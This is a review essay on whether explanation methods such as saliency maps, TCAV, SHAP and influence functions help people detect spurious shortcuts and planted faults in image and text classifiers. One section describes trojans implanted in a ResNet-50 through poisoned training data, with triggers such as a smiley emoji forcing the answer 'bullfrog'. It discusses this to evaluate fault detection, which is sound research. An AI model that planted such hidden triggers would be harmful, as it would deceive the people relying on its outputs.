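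A statistical test found no difference between the two models when the comparison left out the planted signal and included only the anatomical concepts. Measuring how much a model depends on wrists and finger joints therefore doesn't show an engineer whether it also depends on the planted signal.

A method that finds concepts automatically might avoid this problem. The researchers tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and tests the segments as concepts. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. The engineer would also have to use pictures that contain the tag.

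Influence functions similarly require the engineer to start from a tagged X-ray. When the researchers did this, the spurious model's top-ranked training examples included more tagged X-rays than the normal model's. But someone who is not looking for tags may find the list reassuring, because a common check is whether the top examples belong to the right class, and a tagged pre-puberty X-ray brings up other tagged pre-puberty X-rays. The spurious model passes this check more convincingly than the normal one because the tag makes X-rays in that class more alike. Adebayo and colleagues call this illusory confidence.

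The rankings also explain the original model only indirectly. Influence functions can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers calculated them on a simpler model trained to imitate the original. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

### The blinded user study

The user study had 200 participants. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 74 percent had interacted with one. Thirty described themselves as machine-learning researchers and 21 as practitioners, while 52 said they had no familiarity with machine learning.

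As in 2020, participants rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 to 5 and gave a reason for their rating. This time, the rating measured how likely they were to recommend the classifier for deployment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a group that was told about possible spurious signals or to a blinded group that was not. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, influence-function rankings or, as a control, only the model's predictions. Neither of the earlier dog experiments had such a control.

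With four kinds of display, two models and two levels of information, there were 16 conditions. The median ratings were:

| Display | Blinded, normal model | Blinded, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

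The caption explains the asterisks only as marking "statistically significant conditions". The researchers compared the average rating for each explanation with the control group's average in the same condition, so the asterisks probably refer to that comparison. An asterisk can appear where the medians are equal, as with SmoothGrad and the normal model, because two groups with the same median can have different averages. The appendix has a box plot of the responses but no count of people in each condition. Dividing 200 by 16 would not give that count, because some factors varied within a person and others between people.

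Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led blinded participants to reject the spurious model conclusively. Among informed participants, only those with TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. On this reading, the warning mattered but was enough only when combined with TCAV, one of the three explanations.

The blinded results look better when compared with the control group. Without explanations, blinded participants, who had not been told about a fault, gave both the spurious model and the normal model a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they gave the spurious model a 3 and the normal model a 4. If the asterisks mark statistical significance, as they seem to, these explanations made people significantly more cautious about the spurious model. A median of 3 would not keep a defective classifier out of a hospital, but it is some help, and the paper's summary that none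 of the methods was effective omits it.

With influence functions, both models scored 3 in both groups, so the explanations made blinded participants more cautious about both models without helping them tell the models apart.

A warning can make people stricter without improving their judgement. For TCAV, it lowered the spurious model's median rating from 3 to 2 and the normal model's from 4 to 3, so the gap between them stayed at one point. For SmoothGrad, it changed neither median. In the control group, it lowered the rating of the normal model but left the spurious model's at 4.

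The table shows a small benefit from heat maps and TCAV in both groups, and an outright rejection only where informed participants used TCAV. It therefore doesn't show that explanations help only when participants get a hint. These medians are too coarse to settle the question, though, because a five-point scale can miss real changes in the gap.

The false-alarm scores offer a good explanation of why the warning helped so little with SmoothGrad. On dog photographs, SmoothGrad's maps marked the tag about equally in spurious and normal models. Participants who knew to look for a tag could see it highlighted either way, so they could not have identified the defective model by looking more carefully. In this case, the maps carried too little information about the fault for a warning to help.

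In the TCAV condition, it is hard to know why the blinded participants' rating changed from 4 to 3, because the published description doesn't specify which concepts they saw. A chart with a bar for "tag" would have revealed the fault to them, and a chart without that bar would have contained no measurement of the tag.

The experiment also varied only one kind of hint, whether participants were warned about the fault. It did not vary the model's errors, which may have been the strongest hint in the husky test. Warned participants who used SmoothGrad failed to reject the spurious model, but this doesn't show that the husky participants would have succeeded without the two mistakes that hinted at the fault.

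### Choosing a trigger from a list of eight

Participants can learn more about a fault from a list of possible answers than from a general warning. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, asked 1,000 people to identify planted faults from such lists, so their experiment is a useful test of how much the lists help.

The faults were trojans, hidden rules that make a model give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. The researchers planted 12 in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four triggers were small patches pasted onto an image. A smiley emoji, for example, made the model answer "bullfrog" 95.8 percent of the time. Four more triggers were styles applied to the whole image. One of these, the texture of elephant skin, always made the model answer "ice cream". The last four were ordinary objects already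 in the scene. A fork made the model answer "cicada", but only 30.8 percent of the time.

The researchers added these rules by retraining the network on altered data. For each patch or style, they changed one image in 3,000, and for each natural object they relabelled about one in 1,500. The network's accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an engineer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to suspect anything.

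Casper and colleagues argue that explanations of existing pictures can't find faults of this kind unless the user already has pictures with the trigger, which is the same problem as with the clean X-rays. They add that a user who has such pictures may learn as much by simply looking at how the model handles them.

To test heat maps under ideal conditions, they gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a patch. They measured how closely each map matched the patch's location and compared the methods with an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and uses no information about the model. Only occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records how the model's output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. LIME beat it on average, but only modestly.

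The main experiment used feature synthesis, which makes new images instead of explaining existing ones. In the simplest version, the program pastes a random patch into photographs and adjusts the patch's pixels to make the model more confident in a chosen answer, such as "bullfrog". If the model has learned to connect smileys with bullfrogs, the patch may come to resemble a smiley, even if the user has no pictures of that trigger.

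The team tested seven existing tools and two of its own. One of the new tools, SNAFUE, first generates artificial patches, then searches 265,457 natural image patches for those that produce similar activity inside the network. People can describe a photograph of a real object more easily than a swirl of synthetic colours.

Each of the ten surveys had 100 participants, and nobody took more than one. Nine surveys each showed images from a single tool, and the tenth showed the images from all nine. For each of the twelve trojans, participants looked at the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. A thirteenth question checked that they were paying attention.

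None of the nine tools led people to the right trigger more than half the time. The best were two closely related methods that build patches with an image generator, one version of a technique that generates images that most strongly activate the output for a class, and SNAFUE. Combining all nine tools did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin. No tool was successful with the style triggers.

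The task behind these results gave participants and tools a lot of help. Participants knew that a trigger existed, and it was always one of the eight options. The researchers had chosen triggers that the general public would recognise. They also gave the tools the wrong answer to target. Half of the patch and style trojans worked only on one kind of picture (a green star worked only on wallets, for example), and for these the researchers also told the tools which kind.

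An engineer would not have this help. She would have to run the tool for all 1,000 classes and, at ten images per class, look through 10,000 images. She would also have to describe what she saw without a list of options. Someone who can pick "fork" from eight options might think of a comb or a fence when shown the same image without them.

People can therefore fail even when the task lists the correct answer, if the explanation contains too little information about the fault. But the survey can't show how much the list helped, because every participant had one. Researchers could find out by giving half of the participants the same images without the list and asking them to describe the trigger in their own words.

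Casper and colleagues do not treat failure on their benchmark as strong evidence that a tool has no value, because they tested only 12 trojans and another set of options might have produced different results. Another reason they give is that a model learns the link between a trigger and its answer very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Using explanations to confirm a suspicion

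Informed participants can be as realistic as blinded ones, because people who debug models often have a suspicion about what is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, and others that relied on backgrounds, texture or skin tone. An engineer who has read about these cases could check for hospital tags early, and the informed condition is the relevant one for her.

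Adebayo and colleagues accept this use as long as the signal is visible, and they give instructions for it. With a heat map, the engineer should use pictures that contain the suspected signal and explain the output for the class associated with that signal. With TCAV, she should test the signal as a concept against that class. With influence functions, she should start from a picture that contains the signal. She must guess the signal in all three procedures, and in the first two she must also guess the class.

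The engineer still needs to have the real fault on her list. Adebayo makes this point in his thesis, and adds that the method must not flag sound models as faulty. False alarms matter more as the checklist grows. If she tests 20 suspicions on a sound model, using a method that raises a false alarm one time in ten, she can expect two false alarms. This problem is serious for heat maps that highlight any conspicuous tag, but less so for TCAV, which did not flag the normal models in the study.

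Someone who has named the fault may not need an explanation. She can test for the fault directly with the spurious score. If she suspects a tag, for example, she can paste it onto a few hundred clean X-rays and count how many diagnoses change. The researchers used this test, rather than any of the explanations, to establish which of their models were spurious. It also works for the blur, which TCAV and most of the heat-map results did not reveal even with the right hint.

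An explanation is more valuable when she can't easily add the signal to a picture. The type of scanner is one such signal, because nobody can retake an old X-ray on a different machine. But she could collect X-rays from each scanner and use them as a concept for TCAV, which needs examples of a signal but doesn't require adding it to a picture.

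## Tests without people: do the methods report what the model uses?

Researchers test how often explanation methods are wrong by planting a feature, making sure that a model relies on it, and using a program to check whether the explanation marks it. These tests have no participants, so people's beliefs and attention can't affect the result.

### Forcing a model to rely on one feature

Pasting a tag onto one class of X-rays isn't enough for a fair test, because the model might learn the tag, the disease or both. A map that highlights the knee could then be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise this objection to the strict ideal map for the birds-and-dogs network of 2020. That ideal map gave the animal no importance. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate with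 either the background or the animal alone. Some maps that scored low against the strict ideal may therefore have been right.

They avoid the problem by randomizing the labels, so that each image keeps its original label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. They then add the planted feature according to the new label. A model that ignores the feature has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), so one that does better must be using it.

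Suppose researchers have 1,000 knee X-rays, half of them with arthritis. They relabel each one "arthritis" or "healthy" by coin toss (r = 0.5), so the joint no longer carries any information about the label. They paste a tag into the corner of every X-ray whose new label is "arthritis" and train a model. On 1,000 further X-rays prepared in the same way, the model predicts 970 labels correctly. A model that used only the joints would get about 500 right and would have practically no chance of reaching 970 by luck.

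The researchers can now mark the explanation. Zhou and colleagues measure the share of importance that falls on a set of features F:

Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over the features in F ÷ Σ |sᵢ| over all features

where sᵢ is the score that the method gives to feature i. Say the method divides a tagged X-ray into 16 equal patches. It gives the tag's patch a 6, three patches on the joint 3, −2 and 1, and the others 0. Without the minus sign the scores add up to 12, so the tag's share is 6/12, or 50 percent. An even spread would have given it 1/16, about 6 percent, so the method has found something. But the right answer is close to 100 percent, because the model has almost nothing else to go on. An engineer who read this map would think that the model weighed the tag and the joint about equally.

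The same corner matters on an X-ray without a tag, because an empty corner can lead the model to answer "healthy." Zhou and colleagues therefore define F as every region that any version of the manipulation could change, and count importance assigned to those regions as correct whether or not the tag is present.

### Resetting the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the reset test that the 2020 study reused, a cruder test that needs no planted feature. They randomised a network's weights (the numbers it had learned) from the top layer down and compared the resulting maps with the originals. A map that never changes can't reveal a fault the network learned. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network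 trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM weights the patterns in a network's last convolutional layer by their influence on the output and adds them up into a coarse map. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards the negative values at each step back through the network, failed in this study and again in 2020. Its maps did not change however many layers the researchers reset to random values. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The pattern of positive and negative scores in its maps broke down almost as soon as the resetting began, but a viewer could still make out the bird after the researchers had reset several blocks of layers.

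This happens partly because Integrated Gradients and several related methods roughly multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness. For example, two pixels from a black background and two from a white digit might have brightness 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. If the trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 1 and −1, the products are 0, 0, 0.9 and −0.8. After a reset, the gradients might be −1, 3, −2 and 1, which gives 0, 0, −1.8 and 0.8. The digit's signs have flipped, but in both maps the background is blank and the digit stands out. A display that shows only the size of each product will therefore look convincing for either network.

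The other reason is that heat maps can highlight edges in an image even when the network's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a tiny network with one 3-by-3-pixel filter. The gradient at each pixel depends on which units around it are active. In a uniform area, such as a clear sky, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the map is flat, while at an outline the pattern changes and the map shows a line. An ordinary edge detector produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs its input. That finding fits the method's high false-alarm scores on sound models in 2022.

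Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method can pass the test by producing noise. The usual similarity measure depends on how much two maps vary together. Two unrelated noisy maps don't vary together, so they score as very different, which counts as a pass.

They also argue that a good map should sometimes stay the same after a reset. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can use it, so a faithful map will leave the lake dark before and after the reset. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, a reset changes the output itself less than one would expect. Guided Backprop also clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test of how blurring the regions a map ranks highest affects the output.

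These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by the reset test, but they are a weaker defence of a method whose maps stay the same when every layer is random. Guided Backprop could do well in the blurring test simply because the outlines it traces usually belong to the object the model is recognising. Those outlines are a reasonable guess about what matters to most models, but they are little help in finding a faulty model.

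### Which faults the methods find

Zhou and colleagues planted five kinds of artefact in photographs of birds: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, a change in brightness and a shift in hue. They chose eight species, in pairs that a network easily confuses, and collected 1,200 pictures of each species. They then trained 100 networks, each on one pair of species and one artefact, with labels assigned by coin toss. They judged the explanations of the 70 percent of networks that scored above 95 percent on test pictures.

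They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP divides a prediction among the parts of the input using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. It did best, but on average it put only 69 percent of the importance inside a region that covered 40 percent of the picture. A random map would have put 40 percent there. No method came consistently close to 100 percent, and SHAP's results depended heavily on the artefact.

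In a second set of 100 networks, the artefact's visibility varied, for instance through the size of the watermark's lettering. The networks used the artefact however visible it was, so a faithful map should always mark it. SHAP gave more importance to a watermark as it became easier to see, while the other combinations of method and artefact showed no consistent trend. SHAP's trend makes it less useful for debugging, because someone looking through the data would probably notice an obvious watermark unaided and need the explanation to find a faint one.

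The kind of fault also mattered on chest X-rays. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart after adding an artefact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent of the positive training images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark band along the bottom. The test images had the same mix, and accuracy rose with the share of images that had the artefact until it was nearly perfect.

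The first measure is the fraction of the artefact's pixels that fall in the top 10 percent of the map. If a tag has 200 pixels and 150 of them are in the top 10 percent, the score is 0.75. The second measure is the similarity between the maps of one X-ray with and without the artefact. This similarity should fall as the network comes to depend on the artefact. Each test used up to 100 images, and only those where adding the artefact reversed the diagnosis.

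SHAP was the best of five methods that explain a finished network. It found tags very well but struggled with the vertical lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's scoring of patches, because one patch can cover a small tag, while a long thin line runs through many. Only Attri-Net, a classifier that builds its explanation first and bases its diagnosis on it, showed the lines in a way people could interpret. Guided Backprop scored about the same whether or not the network had learned the artefact. This comparison is imperfect, because in the images Sun and colleagues selected, tags affected even a network trained without tags, so a faithful map should give them some weight. Still, the result agrees with the reset test.

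Adebayo's group had judged explanations of X-ray models ineffective a year earlier, but Sun and colleagues concluded that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour. These findings conflict less than they seem to. The four heat-map methods in the earlier study were all based on gradients, and gradient-based methods did badly in the later study too. Sun and colleagues also measured the maps on images that contained the artefact, so they did not test the harder case where an engineer has only clean X-rays.

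The evidence is mixed on whether saliency maps can reveal a cue the model has learned when the image doesn't contain it. In a small demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile". On pictures with the square, the map's highest point fell on it 96 percent of the time for a plain saliency map and 100 percent for Grad-CAM. On pictures without the square, the highest point still fell in that corner 56 and 92 percent of the time, respectively. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), by contrast, reports that Grad-CAM could not reveal a patch planted in a network's training pictures of sheep when applied to a misclassified picture without the patch. The paper instead uses methods that search the training data.

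When a clue always appears in the same corner, a network can learn to check that corner, which may be why the textbook's maps worked. Zhou and colleagues found that methods generally marked a watermark's presence better than its absence. Even a correct map of an absence is hard to use, because it highlights an area where there is nothing to see and the viewer has to guess what is missing.

### The same method on a different model

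Text is convenient for these tests because it is easy to check whether a planted word appears at the top of the explanation. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented words into film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, one word determines the label. In a harder version, that word determines the label only if a second invented word is also present. In a third, the order of two words determines the label.

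The researchers enlarged each collection by 20 percent with such examples and trained two kinds of network: an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word, and BERT, a transformer that processes all the words together. To check that the networks had learned the rule, they tested them on texts where only the invented words predicted the label. Every network trained on the enlarged collections scored at least 99.7 percent, while networks trained on the original data scored 50 percent. A 2022 review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, recommends doing this kind of check before judging an explanation.

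The score is precision, the fraction of the deciding words that appear at the top of the ranking. With two deciding words, a method that puts one of them in the top two scores 0.5. These are results for long film reviews, using one of the better settings for each method:

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
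| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

A researcher who tested only the one-word rule on an LSTM would conclude that all four methods are perfect. With the rule in context, Integrated Gradients does best on the LSTM and the simple gradient does best on BERT, so two papers could recommend different methods and both be right about the network they tested.

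Small settings matter as much. A network represents each word by hundreds of numbers, so the gradient has hundreds of values per word. Researchers have to reduce these to one score. Taking their overall length gave BERT precisions of 0.87 to 1.00 across all the tests, while taking their average gave less than half of that. Bastings and colleagues think this choice explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found a planted word only 12 to 13 percent of the time. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank text, and on one-word rules in film reviews its precision for BERT was 0.99 with one kind of blank and 0.28 with another.

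Bastings and colleagues trained each network only once, and chance differences in training can change an explanation. Zhou and colleagues showed this for attention, the weights some text models use to combine words, which people sometimes read as explanations. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network scored over 97 percent, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received only 8.6 percent of the attention. In a variant where only the articles in the first half of a review mattered, attention to them averaged 15.9 percent over 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7. One run produced a clear pattern that the other ten did not reproduce.

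The networks in these experiments are old, and so are most of the methods. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. These ranged from convolutional networks like those above to several kinds of vision transformer, which cut an image into patches and process them much as BERT processes words. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. Grad-CAM and a close relative scored best on one common measure for most networks but did badly on transformers with a form of attention that needs less computation. The benchmark has no planted features, so it can show that the methods behave differently on newer networks, but not which maps are right. Sun and colleagues' advice to prefer SHAP rests on one convolutional network, so it needs a fresh test before anyone applies it to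 a transformer.

Newer explanation tools show some of the older weaknesses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of the reset test to sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to name. In many settings, features from a random model got interpretability scores similar to those from a trained one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 such features with SHAP and Integrated Gradients, then altered each feature and measured the effect. The importance scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects. Neither method predicted the direction of the effect significantly better than chance.

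It has become easier to find shortcuts that change position or appear in few images, which are hard to catch by looking at one map at a time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a method that averages the importance of each segment and collects the results for a whole dataset in a table. The method detected planted shortcuts that affected only a small fraction of the images. It still depends on the underlying maps, so it can't correct them if they give the shortcut no importance.

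### Are planted faults too clean?

A real model rarely depends on a single, sharply outlined feature that perfectly predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues' main experiment is especially artificial because it assigns labels at random, which leaves the network nothing to learn about birds. A method might fail on such a network and still work on an ordinary one.

The usual reply is that clean faults are an easy test. If a method misses a watermark that is the only clue available, there is little reason to trust it with a faint clue among many, so a failure is more informative than a success. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that natural faults are harder in every respect, and it can't show that the method that scores best on watermarks will also score best on scanner types.

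In more realistic experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained another 120 networks with r between 0.5 and 1. The higher r was, the more informative the birds themselves were. By the rule behind SHAP, the artefact's share for a nearly perfect network should be at least 1.5 − r, or 80 percent when r is 0.7. The share SHAP gave the artefact fell as expected for watermarks, but not for the other artefacts.

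Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, planted nothing in the images. They trained five networks to tell doctors from nurses and varied how many of the doctors in the training pictures were men. For each network, the researchers judged for themselves how many of 200 Grad-CAM maps highlighted a face, hair or another feature associated with gender. The count was 38 for the network whose doctors were all men and 32 for the balanced network. The gap in accuracy between groups was 19.4 percentage points for the first network and 2.0 for the second. Someone who had only the first network would not know that the balanced one also produced 32 such maps.

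Natural shortcuts can also resemble planted ones. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traced connections between concepts inside a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs, and found that the model used graffiti to recognise freight cars and bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds. Earlier work had found the same two shortcuts. Graffiti and bird feeders are distinct objects that a heat map could in principle outline, as it could a tag. The agreement doesn't show how many natural shortcuts of other kinds both methods missed.

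### Does removing a feature break the model?

Researchers who test faithfulness by deleting the top-ranked features don't need to plant anything. But a photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the output may change because of the hole rather than the loss of those features. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that masking can make a network reach its answer by a different internal route, so even an unchanged output may mislead researchers about how the network processed the original image.

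Deletion tests can mislead even when the altered inputs look natural. If either of two tags is enough to make a network answer "arthritis", removing one from an image that has both leaves the answer unchanged, and the test wrongly counts that tag as irrelevant. Some researchers retrain the network on the altered images so that missing regions are no longer unusual inputs. Zhou and colleagues object that the retrained network may use another clue and do just as well, which would make the original clue look unimportant.

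Planting a feature before training avoids most of this, because the network trains on images with and without the feature, so neither kind is unfamiliar. For their two-word rules, Bastings and colleagues also scattered single invented words through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the words themselves would not mark a text as artificial. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle by defining a faithful attribution as one that predicts the effect of a change of a kind the model was trained on.

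The problem doesn't disappear completely, since LIME itself hides parts of the input. For BERT, Bastings and colleagues mostly got better results when LIME replaced words with the unknown-word marker than with the masked-word marker. They suggest this is because only the unknown-word marker had appeared when they trained BERT for its task. For medical images, *RoentMod* (2025) avoids cutting parts out by using an image generator to make realistic changes to chest X-rays.

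### How much of the disagreement this explains

Results can differ between methods because some are less faithful to the model than others. LIME may well have been right about the snow in the husky test, where the clue was large and the classifier simple, while the gradient maps in other studies were partly wrong. Results can also differ between faults. Methods that find a tag fail on blur, hue and thin lines, so a study that plants tags will be more encouraging than one that plants blur, even with the same participants. Because a method's accuracy changes with the network and with settings that a paper may mention only in an appendix, two teams can both use "Integrated Gradients" and give people quite different information.

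But unfaithfulness can't explain failures where the map was right, such as the 2020 background maps that testers saw but did not act on. These tests also don't show how faithful a map has to be to be useful. SHAP's 69 percent is well short of the ideal, but a person might notice a watermark with much less than that if the rest of the importance is spread thinly over the picture.

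## Experiments that measure faithfulness and usefulness together

A map that puts 69 percent of the importance in the right place may be good enough for some readers but not others. A few research teams have therefore tested explanations both computationally and with people. Some of their experiments can show whether the explanation was poor or people misread a good one. A weak correlation between faithfulness scores and people's performance can't show this, because the problem could lie in the explanations, the readers or the scores.

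### Learning to predict a classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) counts an explanation as useful if it helps a person predict a model's behavior on new inputs. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers and heat maps, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps. The researchers hid the maps during the tests because a map can give away an answer without teaching anything. Otherwise, a method that marked the top of the picture for "wolf" and the bottom for "husky" would earn a perfect score.

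The measure is a ratio:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) ÷ P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's answer for a new picture x. ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of someone who has studied K pictures with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of someone who has studied the same pictures without them. A score above 1 means the explanations helped. The researchers chose pictures so that the model was right half the time, so a participant who simply named the true animal would predict the model's answer correctly 50 percent of the time.

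The first of three tasks used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, as in the original husky experiment. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. The team recruited 1,150 crowd workers and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions and attention checks. Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw maps from different attribution methods, one saw no explanations, and one saw a sham map that marks whatever is visually conspicuous and ignores the model.

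| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Sham map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no explanation. The 1.34 for Grad-CAM comes from the three tests on huskies and wolves. People who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 percent of the model's answers, and people without maps predicted 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 percent. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. Colin and colleagues combine them as the area under a curve, but a simple average also gives 1.34. For the plain gradient, the ratios are 0.97, 1.05 and 1.17, which average 1.06.

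The first column shows the results for people who saw only the plain photographs, a comparison group that the 2016 husky test lacked. These people learned something, but those who also saw Grad-CAM maps did about 20 percentage points better in every test. The sham map brought no such gain, so the Grad-CAM maps did more than make people look harder. LIME was not among the six methods, so its 2016 success has not been tested this way.

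No method was best on every task. The plain gradient was near the bottom on the wolf task and tied for best on the leaf task. Colin and colleagues suggest that its speckled maps suit fine features, such as the veins of a leaf, but break up a broad patch of snow into meaningless dots. Grad-CAM's coarse blobs suit the snow but blur the veins.

### What the faithfulness scores missed

Colin and colleagues checked whether faithfulness could explain these differences. They measured it by removing the pixels that each method ranked highest and recording how far the model's score fell. Methods with higher faithfulness scores were no more useful, and some of the least useful methods on wolves and leaves had among the highest scores. Low faithfulness also did not explain the failure on foxes. Two other faithfulness measures were no better at predicting usefulness.

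The comparison has only 18 data points, from six methods on three tasks, and it depends on deletion tests, which can mislead. The fair conclusion is that these particular scores are a poor guide to usefulness. Colin and colleagues go further and suggest that too much focus on faithfulness seems to make explanations less useful. Their data can't support that, because they did not make an explanation more faithful and test whether people did worse with it.

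Different measures of faithfulness also give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that when developers train a model to do better on one measure of how faithful its written reasoning is, its scores on other measures do not consistently improve. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) studied explanations that show which change to an input would alter the answer, and found only weak agreement between automatic scores and people's judgements. Those judgements were ratings of quality, not measures of how well people performed.

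Colin and colleagues looked for a better predictor of usefulness. One candidate was the simplicity of each map, which they measured by its compressed file size. Simpler maps were clearly more useful for wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive, and the fox maps were no more complicated than the others.

Their preferred explanation is that a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights the ears of every fox, the viewer learns that the ears matter, but not whether the network responds to their width, colour or pointedness. To test this, the researchers used a program that approximates human judgements of visual similarity to compare the regions each method had highlighted for the two classes. Across methods, the similarity was 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes but only 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, because snow and grass look very different.

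In at least one exception, the regions that Integrated Gradients highlighted on the leaves had a similarity of 0.41, as high as any on the foxes, yet people still did significantly better with those maps. The fox task also differed from the others in ways besides the similarity of its regions. Still, the explanation is plausible, and Alqaraawi and colleagues made much the same argument in 2020. In their study, people with saliency maps still predicted only 60.7 percent of a network's answers, and the researchers noted that such maps can only show features tied to a particular region.

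If this is right, a person can read a correct map correctly and still not know what the model is doing, so some failures are due to neither unfaithful methods nor careless readers. This matters more for blur than for a hospital tag, because someone who sees where the tag is can also see what it is.

### A map drawn to give away the answer

Researchers can test readers more directly by showing them a map that is guaranteed to contain the answer. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) did this with what they call an oracle in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*.

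In their first task, participants had to say which of two networks would label a picture correctly. Both were supposed to detect trains and buses, but the researchers had trained one on mislabeled data, in which the positive examples were cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 pictures with both networks' answers, then answered 12 questions about individual pictures and 3 about which network a company should deploy at a station. For each network, the oracle highlighted a vehicle if the network had detected a train or bus, and some other object if it had not. When the networks agreed, the more confident one got the brighter highlight. The difference between the two maps always indicated the right answer about the picture.

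In the second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's answer. The oracle conveyed only the general pattern, highlighting the vehicle when blurring it might matter and showing random speckles when blurring would make no difference.

Im and colleagues recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience, excluded one, and divided the rest among seven groups of about six people. On the first task, people without explanations scored 67.8 percent. Those who saw the oracle only while studying scored 72.2 percent, and those who also had it during the test scored 75.6 percent. The corresponding scores on the second task were 56.9, 54.2 and 68.1 percent. None of the differences was statistically significant.

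With only six people per group, the study can't show that the oracle didn't help, because it would probably have missed even an 8-point gain, which would be well worth having. The published margins of error, about 10 points on the first task, are also too narrow, because they match a calculation that treats all of one person's answers as independent. SmoothGrad had both the best and the worst result on the first task, 80.0 percent when people saw its maps only while studying and 48.9 percent when they also saw them during the test. A difference that large suggests that chance strongly affected the results.

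How far participants fell short of a perfect score is more informative than the comparison between groups. Someone who read the oracle correctly and guessed on the three deployment questions would get about 90 percent of the first task right. Participants averaged 75.6 percent with the answer on the screen, so they did not extract all the information in the maps.

But the oracle is not a perfectly faithful explanation. It encodes the answer by a rule that the researchers invented, and does not show how the network reached its output. Participants were not told the rule and had to work it out from 32 pictures. One participant concluded that a network looked for "long horizontal smears". Explaining the rule in one sentence might have closed much of the gap.

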